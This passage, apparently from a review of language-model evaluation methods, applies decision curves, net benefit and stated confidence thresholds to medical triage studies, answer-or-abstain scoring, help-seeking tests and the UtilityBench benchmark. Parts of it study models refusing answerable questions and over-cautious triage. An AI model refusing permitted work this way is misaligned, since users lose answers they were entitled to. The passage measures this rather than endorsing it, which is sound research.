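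The labels affect the comparison even more. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had a doctor review a sample of the models' answers without seeing how the judges had coded them, and this doctor didn't agree that the asthma patients needed the emergency department immediately. If those patients could safely have waited a day, only the 32 ketoacidosis cases were emergencies. ChatGPT Health caught 27 of them (84%), and the cautious system sent all 32 asthma patients to the emergency department needlessly. The cautious system is then better only at thresholds below about 4%. One doctor's opinion is weaker evidence than the agreement of three who consulted guidelines, but it is still a concern that the comparison depends so heavily on a single diagnosis.

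Labels such as "Go to the emergency department now" are judgements about what a patient should do, so they already include the doctors' view of how much risk justifies a trip. For a decision curve, the outcome should be something that happens to the patient, such as respiratory failure within a day without treatment. Otherwise, varying the threshold changes only part of the value judgement, and the rest stays fixed in the labels.

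An evaluator can sometimes choose between systems without settling on a threshold. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three newer models on questions about breathing problems, using 150 answers from each.

| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice not urgent enough | 7 | 14 | 20 |
| Advice too urgent | 8 | 10 | 11 |
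| No clear recommendation | 2 | 3 | 6 |

ChatGPT-5.5 made the fewest errors of every kind, so it is the best of the three however the kinds of error are weighted against each other, provided its errors were no more serious than the others'. That seems true of missed urgency, where it also made the fewest severe errors (2, against 5 and 8). The differences in over-triage are small enough to be due to chance.

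### Decision curves for hospital patients

A few studies from 2026 plot decision curves for language models using real patients with known outcomes. This avoids the problem with labels, but the patients had already reached a hospital, and doctors or researchers had organised the information about them.

*Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues, 2026) studied 216 patients at one Turkish hospital who had bled into the space around the brain from a burst aneurysm. In the days after such a bleed, part of the brain can lose its blood supply, which is called delayed cerebral ischemia. GPT-5.5 Thinking and two experienced intensive care specialists estimated each patient's risk of this from records up to day 1, then day 3, then day 5. A separate panel assessed whether each patient had developed the condition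 and reached a definite answer for 201, of whom 60 had developed it.

GPT-5.5's AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.75 over the three stages, and the specialists' ranged from 0.71 to 0.76. The action in the decision curve analysis was to classify a patient as high-risk so that they would get closer monitoring or more scans. The model had a higher net benefit than the treat-all and treat-none strategies, mainly at low to moderate thresholds, and its curve largely overlapped with the specialists' curves.

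GPT-5.5 and the specialists differed more in the risk categories they assigned. Averaged over the three stages, GPT-5.5 rated as low-risk about 7% of the patients who later developed the condition, compared with roughly 17% for the specialists. But it also rated as moderate or high-risk about 70% of the patients who stayed well, compared with about 47% for the specialists. If doctors monitored everyone not rated low-risk, using GPT-5.5's ratings instead of the specialists' would catch about 3 more cases per 100 patients and lead to about 16 more patients being monitored needlessly. That is worthwhile only for someone with a threshold below roughly 16%. Ay and colleagues likewise attribute the model's fewer misses to greater caution, since it was no better at distinguishing patients who would develop the condition from those who would not.

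The comparison has several weaknesses:

- **Coarse estimates:** the specialists chose from four ranges of probability, which the researchers replaced with their midpoints. At every threshold from just above 12.5% to 37.5%, the specialists' curve therefore counts the same patients as positive, while GPT-5.5 could give any whole percentage. When the researchers put GPT-5.5's estimates into the same four ranges, its AUROC on day 1 fell from 0.70 to 0.67, and they could no longer show that it was about as good as the specialists at that stage.
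- **Late information:** 16 of the 60 patients already showed signs of the condition by day 5. Without them, GPT-5.5's final AUROC was 0.71, with almost no improvement since day 1.
- **Missing patients:** the study left out 13 patients who died or were declared brain-dead before day 5, and there was no test at a second hospital.
- **A simple rival:** SEBES, a score for brain swelling on the first scan, had an AUROC of 0.72 by itself. Doctors who already use it would need to know whether the model adds any net benefit.

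In *Large Language Model Decision Support for Cranial CT in Pediatric Head Trauma*, Cesur, Halici and Kurtoglu (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.2's advice on whether to give a child with a head injury a CT scan, which can reveal a dangerous injury but exposes the child to radiation. They gave it the records of 819 children at another Turkish hospital and allowed it to answer only "CT recommended" or "CT not recommended". The outcome was surgery, intensive care, intubation, lasting neurological damage or death, and 143 children had at least one of these.

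ChatGPT recommended a scan for 530 children, of whom 130 needed one and 400 did not. It missed another 13 who needed a scan. PECARN, a widely used rule for the same decision, found 132 of these 143 children but would have led to 557 needless scans. These counts are enough to calculate net benefit per 1,000 children.

| Threshold | ChatGPT | PECARN | Scan all | Scan none | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
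| 2% | 148.8 | 147.3 | 157.8 | 0 | Scan all |
| 5% | 133.0 | 125.4 | 131.2 | 0 | ChatGPT |
| 10% | 104.5 | 85.6 | 82.9 | 0 | ChatGPT |
| 20% | 36.6 | −8.9 | −31.7 | 0 | ChatGPT |

ChatGPT's advice is the best of the four at thresholds between 4.5% and 24.5%. Below 4.5%, scanning every child is better, because 13 of the 289 children (4.5%) whom ChatGPT would not have scanned had a bad outcome. Many doctors and parents may have thresholds that low. PECARN's designers aimed to miss almost no serious injuries, which suggests they considered a missed injury far worse than 21 needless scans.

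The study's main decision curve is for a regression model that combines ChatGPT's recommendation with other clinical information. The model appears to have been fitted and tested on the same children. A second curve, for the recommendation alone, shows a lower net benefit. A reader who looked only at the higher curve would overestimate the value of ChatGPT's advice.

Cesur and colleagues also included only children whom doctors had chosen to scan, leaving out 647 who were not scanned. A recommendation to scan would have changed what happened only for those 647. Serious injuries were presumably rarer among them, so ChatGPT's false alarms would probably reduce its net benefit more in the full population. PECARN may also have performed worse than it would in ordinary use, because the researchers had to reconstruct its categories from records. It caught 92% of important injuries here, compared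 with 96% to 100% in earlier studies, although those studies used a narrower outcome.

Miscalibration can also limit a language model's usefulness to a narrow range of thresholds. Matsumoto, Ishihara and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage*, asked GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to predict which of 175 Japanese patients with bleeding in the brain would die in hospital or leave it disabled. The models had AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.85, compared with 0.85 for a model trained on earlier patients from the same hospital. But the GPT models' probabilities were too low, and they provided a net benefit only at higher thresholds. Giving them the trained model's predictions partly corrected the probabilities, but their net benefit was still no better than the trained model's. The researchers didn't link the predictions to a particular treatment,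 so it's unclear whether doctors or patients would use the higher thresholds.

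## Scoring answers and abstentions at a stated confidence level

People also ask chatbots factual questions, such as when a treaty came into force. An unsure chatbot can answer anyway or abstain by saying "I don't know". The net benefit formula applies to this choice if we treat answering as acting. A right answer is then a true positive, a wrong answer is a false positive, and an abstention is a missed case if the model's best guess would have been right.

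Accuracy counts an abstention as an error, so a model can only gain by guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reviews ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for abstaining. The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the prompt. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points at 0.9.

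If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is above t. Over n questions, the average score is

right answers/n − (wrong answers/n) × t/(1 − t).

This scoring rule has the same form as net benefit. Abstaining on every question corresponds to the treat-none policy and scores 0, and answering every question corresponds to treat-all. At a threshold of 0.9, giving a wrong answer is 9 times as bad as withholding a right one. The thresholds in this section are much higher than those for chest pain, where failing to send someone who needs care is usually worse than sending someone who doesn't.

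The analogy is imperfect because medical models tested on the same patients share the same prevalence, whereas here the outcome is whether a particular model's answer is right. A model that is right more often has a higher "prevalence" and a higher maximum score, so the score combines a model's accuracy with how well it selects which questions to answer. The score also treats an abstention as having no downside for the user beyond the missing answer, but someone with chest pain who gets "I don't know" still has to decide whether to go to hospital.

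### Two models and 100 questions

Suppose model A answers all 100 questions and gets 70 right and 30 wrong. Model B gets 55 right and 5 wrong, and abstains on the other 40. Model A is more accurate, at 70% compared with 55%.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Model A | Model B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 55 | Model A |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 60 | 53.3 | Model A |
| 0.375 | 0.6 | 52 | 52 | Tie |
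| 0.5 | 1 | 40 | 50 | Model B |
| 0.75 | 3 | −20 | 40 | Model B |
| 0.9 | 9 | −200 | 10 | Model B |

Model A gives 40 more answers than model B, 15 of them right and 25 wrong. These extra answers are worth having only for someone who would accept an answer with a 37.5% chance of being right, so model B scores higher at every threshold above 0.375. Above 0.7, getting no answers is better than using model A, while model B's net benefit stays positive until about 0.92.

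*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the follow-up article by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), reports a similar comparison with real models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. So o4-mini is better only for someone with a threshold below about 8%. When the models were told never to abstain, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate than o4-mini (21.8% against 20.2%), so its lower accuracy in the ordinary test came from abstaining.

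In the 2026 article's version of the rule, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. Subtracting t from all three and dividing by 1 − t gives the original scores, so the two versions rank models the same way at any given threshold. Some researchers instead multiply the original scores by 1 − t, so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. As with net benefit and regret, this rescaling can change the ranking when someone averages scores over thresholds.

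### Do frontier models follow the threshold?

The table above assumes that each model gives the same answers at every threshold. Stating t is meant to let a model answer more questions when errors do little harm and fewer when they do a lot. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. A model that managed it could be the best choice for users with very different thresholds.

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with confidence thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. All four abstained more as the threshold rose. At a threshold of 0.5, stating the rule raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 per question and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. But at 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored below zero, so they were still giving too many wrong answers.

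The researchers also tried to reduce errors by having the model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. In the ordinary test, this lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have rejected it. With a stated threshold of 0.5, the same method raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55. It helped the other three models too.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a more discouraging result from a test called RiskEval. The test varied the stated penalty for a wrong answer up to a maximum of 100 points, at which the implied threshold is 99%, and asked models for their confidence as well as their answers. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The models, which included Gemini 3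 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V3.2, almost never abstained, however large the penalty. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then ignored the models' own decisions and kept an answer only if its stated confidence was above the threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised the scores of all ten models they list. GPT-5-mini went from −0.54 to −0.09 and GPT-5-nano from −0.69 to almost zero, on a scale that divides each score by the penalty plus one. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have useful information about their own uncertainty but don't use it. That is partly right, but most of the models were also badly overconfident, which no decision rule can fully correct. All ten still scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

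### Moon's study of 12 open checkpoints

A model that abstains more after reading a scoring rule may be responding to the mention of abstention instead of the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 checkpoints (saved versions) of small open models, taken from three stages in the training of OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. The prompts used Kalai and colleagues' 2026 wording. Moon also tried adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" on 500 questions, half from the trivia dataset TriviaQA and half from PopQA.

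| Average share of questions on which the checkpoints abstained | Without the added line | With the added line |
|---|---|---|
| No threshold stated | 4% | 54% |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 24% | 93% |
| Threshold of 0.75 | 20% | 91% |
| Threshold of 0.9 | 19% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, adding the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. A higher threshold should raise abstention or leave it unchanged, but going from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. Other wording changes also affected abstention more than the threshold did. Two paraphrases of the same rule at 0.75 led to abstention rates of 35% and 10%.

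Abstention was already at 93%, so it had little room to rise. But it didn't rise without the line either, and in four other open models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the line, it rose by at most 3.4 points. Another possible defence is that a model could be following the rule if its confidence was below 50% for nearly all its answers. Moon accepts that this would explain most of the flat results with the added line. In that case the models' confidence was much too low, because a threshold of 0.5 on recalibrated probabilities would have let through 46% of the answers, of which 71% were right.

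This defence doesn't work for the prompts without the line. A model that declines a question at one threshold shouldn't answer it at a higher one unless its confidence has changed. The checkpoints broke this rule on an average of 13.5% of questions across five thresholds, and the worst checkpoint broke it on 40%. At a threshold of 0.75, all 12 checkpoints scored below zero.

To test whether the models lacked a good estimate of their chance of being right, Moon supplied one. On 50 questions, the prompt showed the model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The models' average response to the threshold was 0.037, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (following it exactly). Two larger open models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two models had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from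 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only about 3 points.

### Small models and frontier models

On a verified version of SimpleQA, the final versions of Moon's four small models scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, as Kalai and colleagues' frontier models had. But none of Moon's models abstained detectably more at 0.9 than at 0.75, whereas the frontier models did.

Size probably explains some of this, though the evidence is mixed. RiskEval included commercial models and found almost no response. Moon cites a study in which large models abstained more at higher thresholds but were far from exact. GPT-4o, for example, abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%. In the triage experiments, GPT-5.4 followed stated cost ratios closely and the two Claude models only partly. The studies used different questions and wording, so they can't show how much of the difference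 comes from the models. An evaluator shouldn't assume that a model which follows a threshold in one task will follow it in another.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

Alternatively, a separate program can apply the threshold. Moon told each checkpoint to give its best guess and never abstain, then asked it in a new conversation whether the guess was true. Moon recalibrated the resulting probability on questions with known answers and kept the guess only if the probability was above t. The next table gives the results as net right answers per 100 questions.

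| Threshold | Share answered, added line | Share answered, external threshold | Score, added line | Score, external threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 5 | 18 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 3 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | −5 | 1 |

The external threshold was clearly better at 0.5 for all 12 checkpoints. At 0.75 the difference could be due to chance, and at 0.9 it would disappear if about three replies per checkpoint had received different grades. Choosing perfectly which guesses to keep would score 47 at every threshold, so even the external threshold missed most of the possible benefit.

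It also depended on recalibrating with the right questions. In the table, these came from the same two datasets as the test questions. When Moon recalibrated on TriviaQA alone and applied the result to PopQA at a threshold of 0.75, the program let through 29% of the answers and scored below zero, about 28 net right answers per 100 questions worse than the added line. When Moon recalibrated on PopQA and applied the result to TriviaQA, the program let through too few answers, but at a threshold of 0.5 it still beat the added line by about 21.

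Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, had a similar problem with a more elaborate method. They trained a separate component to judge which of Qwen3-14B's answers to show, and tested it at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. On TriviaQA, it showed 30.9% of the answers, compared with 20.2% for a simple recalibrated filter, and the share of wrong answers among them fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second dataset, NQ-Open, it beat the filter but scored worse than always abstaining. An external threshold guarantees that a system never answers more questions as t rises, but the answers it shows may still be wrong too often.

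### Training models to follow a stated threshold

Earlier attempts to train one model to follow many thresholds failed, and some researchers concluded that a single model might not be able to do it. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace the failure to how the training method normalizes rewards. The method samples several responses to a question, gives each a reward, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose four responses are right and four are wrong. At a threshold of 0.5, right responses get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get −1. At 0.9, they get 1 and −9. After normalization, both sets become 1 and −1, so training no longer reflects the larger penalty for errors at the higher threshold. Only groups that also include an abstention keep this information, and such groups were rare.

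He and colleagues removed the division. They also scaled down the rewards at high thresholds, more so as training went on, so that the large penalties would not dominate. They trained two Qwen3 models on 30,000 mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Over eight benchmarks, raising the stated threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the smaller model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49% and its accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%.

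This shows that one small model can learn to respond to a stated threshold, but not that users can rely on the number, since 81% accuracy is too low for someone who asked for 90%. On SimpleQA's hard factual questions, the small model's accuracy fell short of the threshold by an average of 38 percentage points, and the larger model's by 37. He and colleagues also compared their trained models with models that state their confidence and let a program decide whether to answer. Using a program gave the higher average score with the smaller model (0.235 against 0.214), while training gave the higher score with the larger one (0.261 against 0.236).

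What a model learns may also depend on the exact wording of the training prompts. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and the model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds answered 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, but it answered 93% at 0.75 when Moon added a request to keep replies to a few words.

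In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) studied decisions about whether to act rather than whether to answer. They wrote 200 cases from 20 datasets in areas such as medicine, finance and education. In one, a student has passed none of their courses, unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, so the threshold for offering support is a 9.1% chance of dropout. Each case came with five pairs of costs, implying thresholds from 9.1% to 90.9%, and eight ways of describing those costs, such as insurance or a bet.

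Yamin and colleagues first asked six small models, with up to 12 billion parameters, for the probability of the outcome without mentioning any costs. They then added the costs and asked for a probability and an action. Before training, the models often changed their probabilities when only the costs had changed, and chose actions that didn't follow from the probabilities they had stated. The researchers then trained the models to keep their original probability and take the action with the lowest expected cost. This made the models' decisions substantially more coherent, and in many situations the improvement carried over to new subjects and new descriptions of the costs.

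Some cases were missing one or both costs. The right response to these was to say what was missing and make no decision. Models trained on them learned to do this but became worse at cases that included both costs. A system that used one model to check for missing costs and another to decide gave the best overall results for five of the six models.

The training preserves whatever probability the model first gave, even a badly miscalibrated one, so a coherent decision can still be a bad one.

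### Asking an expert at a cost

Besides answering or abstaining, an unsure model may be able to pass the question to an expert. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on 2,291 multiple-choice questions under 54 combinations of expert accuracy, fees and penalties for waiting. A right answer earned 1 point, whether it came from the model or the expert. If the expert is right 80% of the time and asking deducts 0.1 points, the expected score from asking is 0.7, so a model should ask only when its own chance of being right is below 70%.

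At the highest penalty for waiting, 1.5 points, asking the expert scored −0.5 at best, while a wrong answer from the model scored 0. Asking was therefore a mistake whatever the model's confidence, but the seven models still asked between 20.8% and 94.1% of the time. A small penalty of 0.1 points should have reduced requests for help by 10 to 16 percentage points, but in four models it increased them by 12 to 14. In a broader test of 46 models, including GPT-6 Sol, the models differed widely, and 16 clearly asked more than half the time at the highest penalty.

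All seven models could nearly always pick the larger of two numbers, but they struggled to combine accuracy and penalty to choose an action. In numerical problems that gave both, they chose the better action only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time. Giving them the expected score of each action raised this to between 83.4% and 99.7%. In the question-answering task, however, supplying the scores made the models' own answers less accurate.

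Training reduced the points lost through poor choices by 59% to 87%, but it also made the models less consistent. Consulting an expert who is 80% accurate for a 0.1-point deduction is worth the same as consulting one who is 90% accurate for a 0.2-point deduction, but the trained models were more likely than before to treat such equivalent offers differently.

You et al. also let an external rule choose between the model's answer and the expert's, which gained 0.18 to 0.27 points per question over the models' own choices. A rule that used only each model's overall accuracy gained just as much as one that used its confidence on each question. The improvement therefore seems to have come from weighing the points at stake correctly rather than from identifying which questions the model would get wrong.

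### Two separate measurements

An evaluator should separately measure how good a model's answers are at each threshold and whether the model adjusts its behaviour to the threshold a user states. Suppose model B from the earlier example ignores the threshold and always gives the same 60 answers. Model C answers fewer questions as the threshold rises, but it chooses which ones to answer at random, so 60% of its answers are right at every threshold.

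| Threshold | Answers, model B | Score, model B | Answers, model C | Score, model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 50 | 80 | 16 |
| 0.75 | 60 | 40 | 40 | −24 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 10 | 10 | −30 |

Model C responds to the threshold and model B doesn't, but model B is much more useful at all three thresholds. An evaluator who looked only at the scores might think that model B adjusts to its users, and one who saw just the abstention rates might prefer model C.

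For the first measurement, the evaluator can draw a decision curve from the scores at each stated threshold. Also applying an external threshold to the same model's answers would show how much better the model could do with the information it has. For the second measurement, the evaluator must ask the same questions at every threshold and count those the model declines at a lower threshold but answers at a higher one. Repeating this with different wording, and with abstention offered but no threshold stated, helps separate the effect of the threshold from the effect of the wording.

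Both measurements depend on what counts as an abstention. In Moon's study, the main grader was a language model, which classified about 20% of replies to the original prompts as abstentions. In more than a third of these, the first sentence didn't state the abstention. Under a simpler rule based only on the first sentence, almost no replies from three of the four model families counted as abstentions.

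Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold. An evaluator should therefore also test the model without stating one, then score that single set of answers across the range of thresholds users might have, as with a chatbot that answers only "go" or "wait".

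## Using fixed costs instead of a range

At any one point on a decision curve, every needless action counts the same. That works when all the cases involve one decision, such as whether to go to hospital. But people might ask a general chatbot about a cocktail and then about a drug dose, and a wrong answer about the dose could do far more harm. An evaluator can allow for this by giving each question its own fixed cost.

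Fixed costs also produce a single ranking, even where decision curves would cross, so a company that must release one model knows which to pick. Nobody has to interpret a curve, which many people find difficult. In their 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues recall meetings where presenters showed a decision curve and then admitted they didn't understand it. Fixed costs are subjective, but *Making Patient-Specific Treatment Decisions Using Prognostic Variables and Utilities of Clinical Outcomes* calls this a strength, since tradeoffs between risks and benefits are subjective anyway.

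### How UtilityBench sets its costs

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies fixed costs to 15,000 questions. Half have known answers and come from 17 existing datasets in areas such as medicine, law and coding. The other half come from AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that a model should decline, for example because they leave out necessary information. The benchmark uses four payoffs, where L is the cost of a wrong answer to a given question.

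| Response | Question has an answer | Model should refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +1 | not possible |
| Wrong answer | −L | −L |
| Refusal | −2 | +1 |

To estimate L, the researchers had language models compare the questions in 18,750 groups of four. In each group, the models picked the questions where a wrong answer would do the most and the least harm to an ordinary adult who relied on it. Two models judged each group, and more were added if the first two disagreed. The researchers then used a statistical model to turn these choices into a scale. They set the median cost at 2 because studies of financial decisions suggest that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains. The costs range from 0.07 to 104.7, with a mean of 5.1. A question about treating hand tremors has a cost of 14.56, and one about what two cocktails have in common has a cost of 1.07.

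To check the language models' ranking, 25 master's and PhD students made the same kind of comparison for 1,500 of the questions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.71. They also agreed among questions from the same source, so the agreement wasn't only due to broad differences, such as medical questions seeming more serious than trivia.

This shows that people and models roughly agree about which errors are worse, but not about how much worse they are. If one question has 10 times the cost of another, the odds are about 10 to 1 that a judge would call an error on the first more harmful. Nearly everyone would say that losing £200 is worse than losing £100, so this method would give the larger loss a far higher cost, even though it is only twice as large.

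### When a model should answer

Suppose a question has an answer, and the model's answer has a probability p of being right. Answering is worth p − (1 − p) × L on average, and refusing is worth −C, where C is the price of a needless refusal. The model should therefore answer when

p ≥ (L − C)/(1 + L).

If C is 0, this is the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues with a separate penalty for each question. UtilityBench sets C to 2, which lowers the threshold considerably.

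| Cost of a wrong answer | Threshold if C = 0 | Threshold if C = 2 | Threshold if C = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (median) | 67% | 0 | always answer |
| 5.1 (mean) | 84% | 51% | always answer |
| 14.56 (hand tremors) | 94% | 81% | 42% |
| 104.7 (maximum) | 99% | 97% | 91% |

With C at 2, a model that can tell the median question has an answer should guess, even if it has no information about what the answer is. On the cocktail question, a wrong answer loses 1.07 points and a refusal loses 2, so making up an answer scores better than saying "I don't know", even though most users would probably prefer the latter.

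Models often can't be sure that a question has an answer, which makes caution more worthwhile. If there is a 20% chance that the median question has no answer, a model should answer it only if it would be right at least 25% of the time when an answer exists.

### Results for 20 models

Lei and colleagues tested 20 models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. They instructed the models to answer only if they had enough information and were confident, but didn't mention any costs. The results therefore show how well each model's usual caution suits the benchmark's costs, not whether it could adjust to costs stated by a user. The score, UtilityAUC, runs from 0 for the worst possible responses to 1 for the best. The third column below is the average of the first two and gives the share of all questions that a model handled correctly.

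| Model | Right answers | Right refusals | Handled correctly | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 76.8% | 0.823 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9% | 86.6% | 79.2% | 0.813 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70.0% | 81.9% | 76.0% | 0.779 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 68.7% | 0.730 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 76.4% | 71.2% | 0.668 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 59.8% | 59.5% | 59.6% | 0.635 |

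GPT-5.6 Sol gave the most right answers of all 20 models but ranked 14th on utility. Gemini 3.6 Flash ranked first on utility, although its share of right answers was 13 percentage points lower than Sol's. Much of the difference comes from questions that a model should refuse to answer. In one of these, two named women approach a man in a bar, and the model has to say which is a prostitute, with no evidence about either. Sol picked one of the women, while Gemini refused to answer.

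An accuracy measure that credited correct refusals would also have put Gemini 3.6 Flash ahead of Sol. Ranking all 20 models by the share of questions they handled correctly gives nearly the same order as UtilityAUC, with a rank correlation of 0.88 and the same eight models at the top. The costs therefore change the ranking much less than a comparison with ordinary accuracy suggests, though they do reverse some pairs. Gemini 3 Flash handled more questions correctly than Gemini 3.6 Flash, but it gave about 4 more wrong answers per 100 questions, and its utility was lower.

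The comparison leaves out the policy of refusing every question, the equivalent of "treat none". That policy would earn 1 point on half the questions and lose 2 on the other half, averaging −0.5. Given the mean and median costs, its UtilityAUC would be at least 0.70, higher than the scores of GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

More reasoning didn't reliably help. In four models it raised the share of right answers by 7 to 18 percentage points but lowered the share of right refusals by 9 to 24 points. Utility rose by 0.03 in GPT-5.6 Luna, fell by 0.06 in MiMo V2.5 and barely changed in the other two. Only one of four models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, did better when asked to consider the consequences of an error before answering than when simply told to refuse if unsure.

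### What the utility curve varies

UtilityAUC is the area under a curve that plots a model's average utility against the share of its responses that are kept. To draw the curve, the evaluator ranks the responses by a score such as the model's stated confidence, keeps those at the top and replaces the rest with refusals. The costs are the same at every point on this curve, whereas the weight on errors changes along a decision curve. A utility curve can therefore show whether a model's most confident answers are its most useful ones, but not which model would suit someone with different values.

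The main comparison ranked responses by a score of 1 for an answer and 0 for a refusal. The curve therefore runs in a straight line until it includes all the model's answers, then stays flat. If two models end up with the same average utility, and both do better than refusing everything, the one that answered fewer questions reaches that level sooner and has the larger area. So UtilityAUC favours models that answer less, beyond what the four payoffs imply. In a test on 3,000 questions, ranking responses by stated confidence rather than by this score raised the UtilityAUC of five models by 0.03 to 0.065.

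### The price of a needless refusal

When a model refuses a question it could have answered, the user may turn to customer support or another system, which has limited capacity. Lei and colleagues treat the penalty for a refusal as the value of that capacity. This makes sense in principle, but they chose a penalty of 2 rather than measuring it. To see how much this choice matters, they recalculated the scores for penalties from 0 to 64. The ranking changed little between 0.5 and 4, more noticeably at 8, and substantially from 16 upwards. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a cautious model, was near the top when refusals carried no penalty and fell as the penalty increased, while GPT-5.6 Sol rose.

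These tests keep the median cost of a wrong answer at 2, which is also a choice. According to the published rates, Sol gives about 18 more wrong answers per 100 questions than Gemini 3.6 Flash and 10 fewer needless refusals. If both models' wrong answers have the same average cost, Sol has the higher average utility only when the cost of a refusal is high enough relative to that of a wrong answer.

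| Average cost of a wrong answer | Sol is better if a needless refusal costs more than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 4.4 |
| 5.1 | 10.1 |
| 10 | 18.9 |

A company with few support staff and mostly harmless questions could reasonably choose Sol.

The benchmark also gives 1 point for a right answer, whether the question is about a drug dose or a cocktail. As with net benefit, the value of success is fixed and only the harm of errors varies. A right answer about urgent treatment is presumably worth more than one about cocktails, so a model should lose more for refusing to answer questions about treatment.

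### Full decision analysis

In a full decision analysis, the analyst assigns a utility to every outcome, draws a tree of each action's possible results, estimates the probability of each branch, and chooses the action with the highest average utility. In medicine, utilities usually run from 0 for death to 1 for full health, and multiplying a utility by the years spent in that state of health gives quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs). In an example from *Medical decision analysis for personalized oncology at the patient bedside*, ten years of life after losing an organ, with a utility of 0.9, count as 9 QALYs.

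Dehmer, O'Keefe and colleagues (2022), in *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease*, did such an analysis for the US Preventive Services Task Force. Daily aspirin prevents some heart attacks and strokes but causes some serious bleeding. The researchers simulated 100,000 people for each combination of sex, age group and cardiovascular risk, with and without aspirin, up to age 100. In the simulation, one event could change the risk of later ones, and people stopped taking aspirin after a major bleed.

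Among women with a 10% risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years, those who started aspirin in their 40s gained 35.1 QALYs per 1,000 women, while those who started in their 70s lost 6.1. No single risk threshold could be right for both groups. In the same analysis, men who started in their 40s at the same risk gained 48.0 QALYs per 1,000 if they took aspirin for life, but only 35.1 if they stopped at 65.

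But a small difference in how much people mind taking a pill every day can reverse the result. The main analysis assumes that they don't mind at all. If taking the pill reduces quality of life by 0.5%, or about two days of healthy life a year, the gain of 35.1 for women in their 40s becomes a loss of 79.4. The gain disappears at a reduction of about 0.15%, or roughly half a day a year. The task force left the choice to individuals aged 40 to 59 with a risk of at least 10%, as HealthDay's *USPSTF* reports, and found no net benefit in starting at 60 or older.

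Utilities are also hard to collect. *How patients with atrial fibrillation value different health outcomes* used the standard gamble, in which people state the risk of death they would accept to avoid a given state of health. Of 180 patients with this heart rhythm disorder, 69 agreed to take part and 57 completed the interview. Their median utility was 0.675 for a mild stroke and 0 for a severe one, so at least half considered a severe stroke no better than death. But the mean for a severe stroke was 0.189, and patients' values varied widely. The study advises caution in using the figures to choose an individual patient's treatment.

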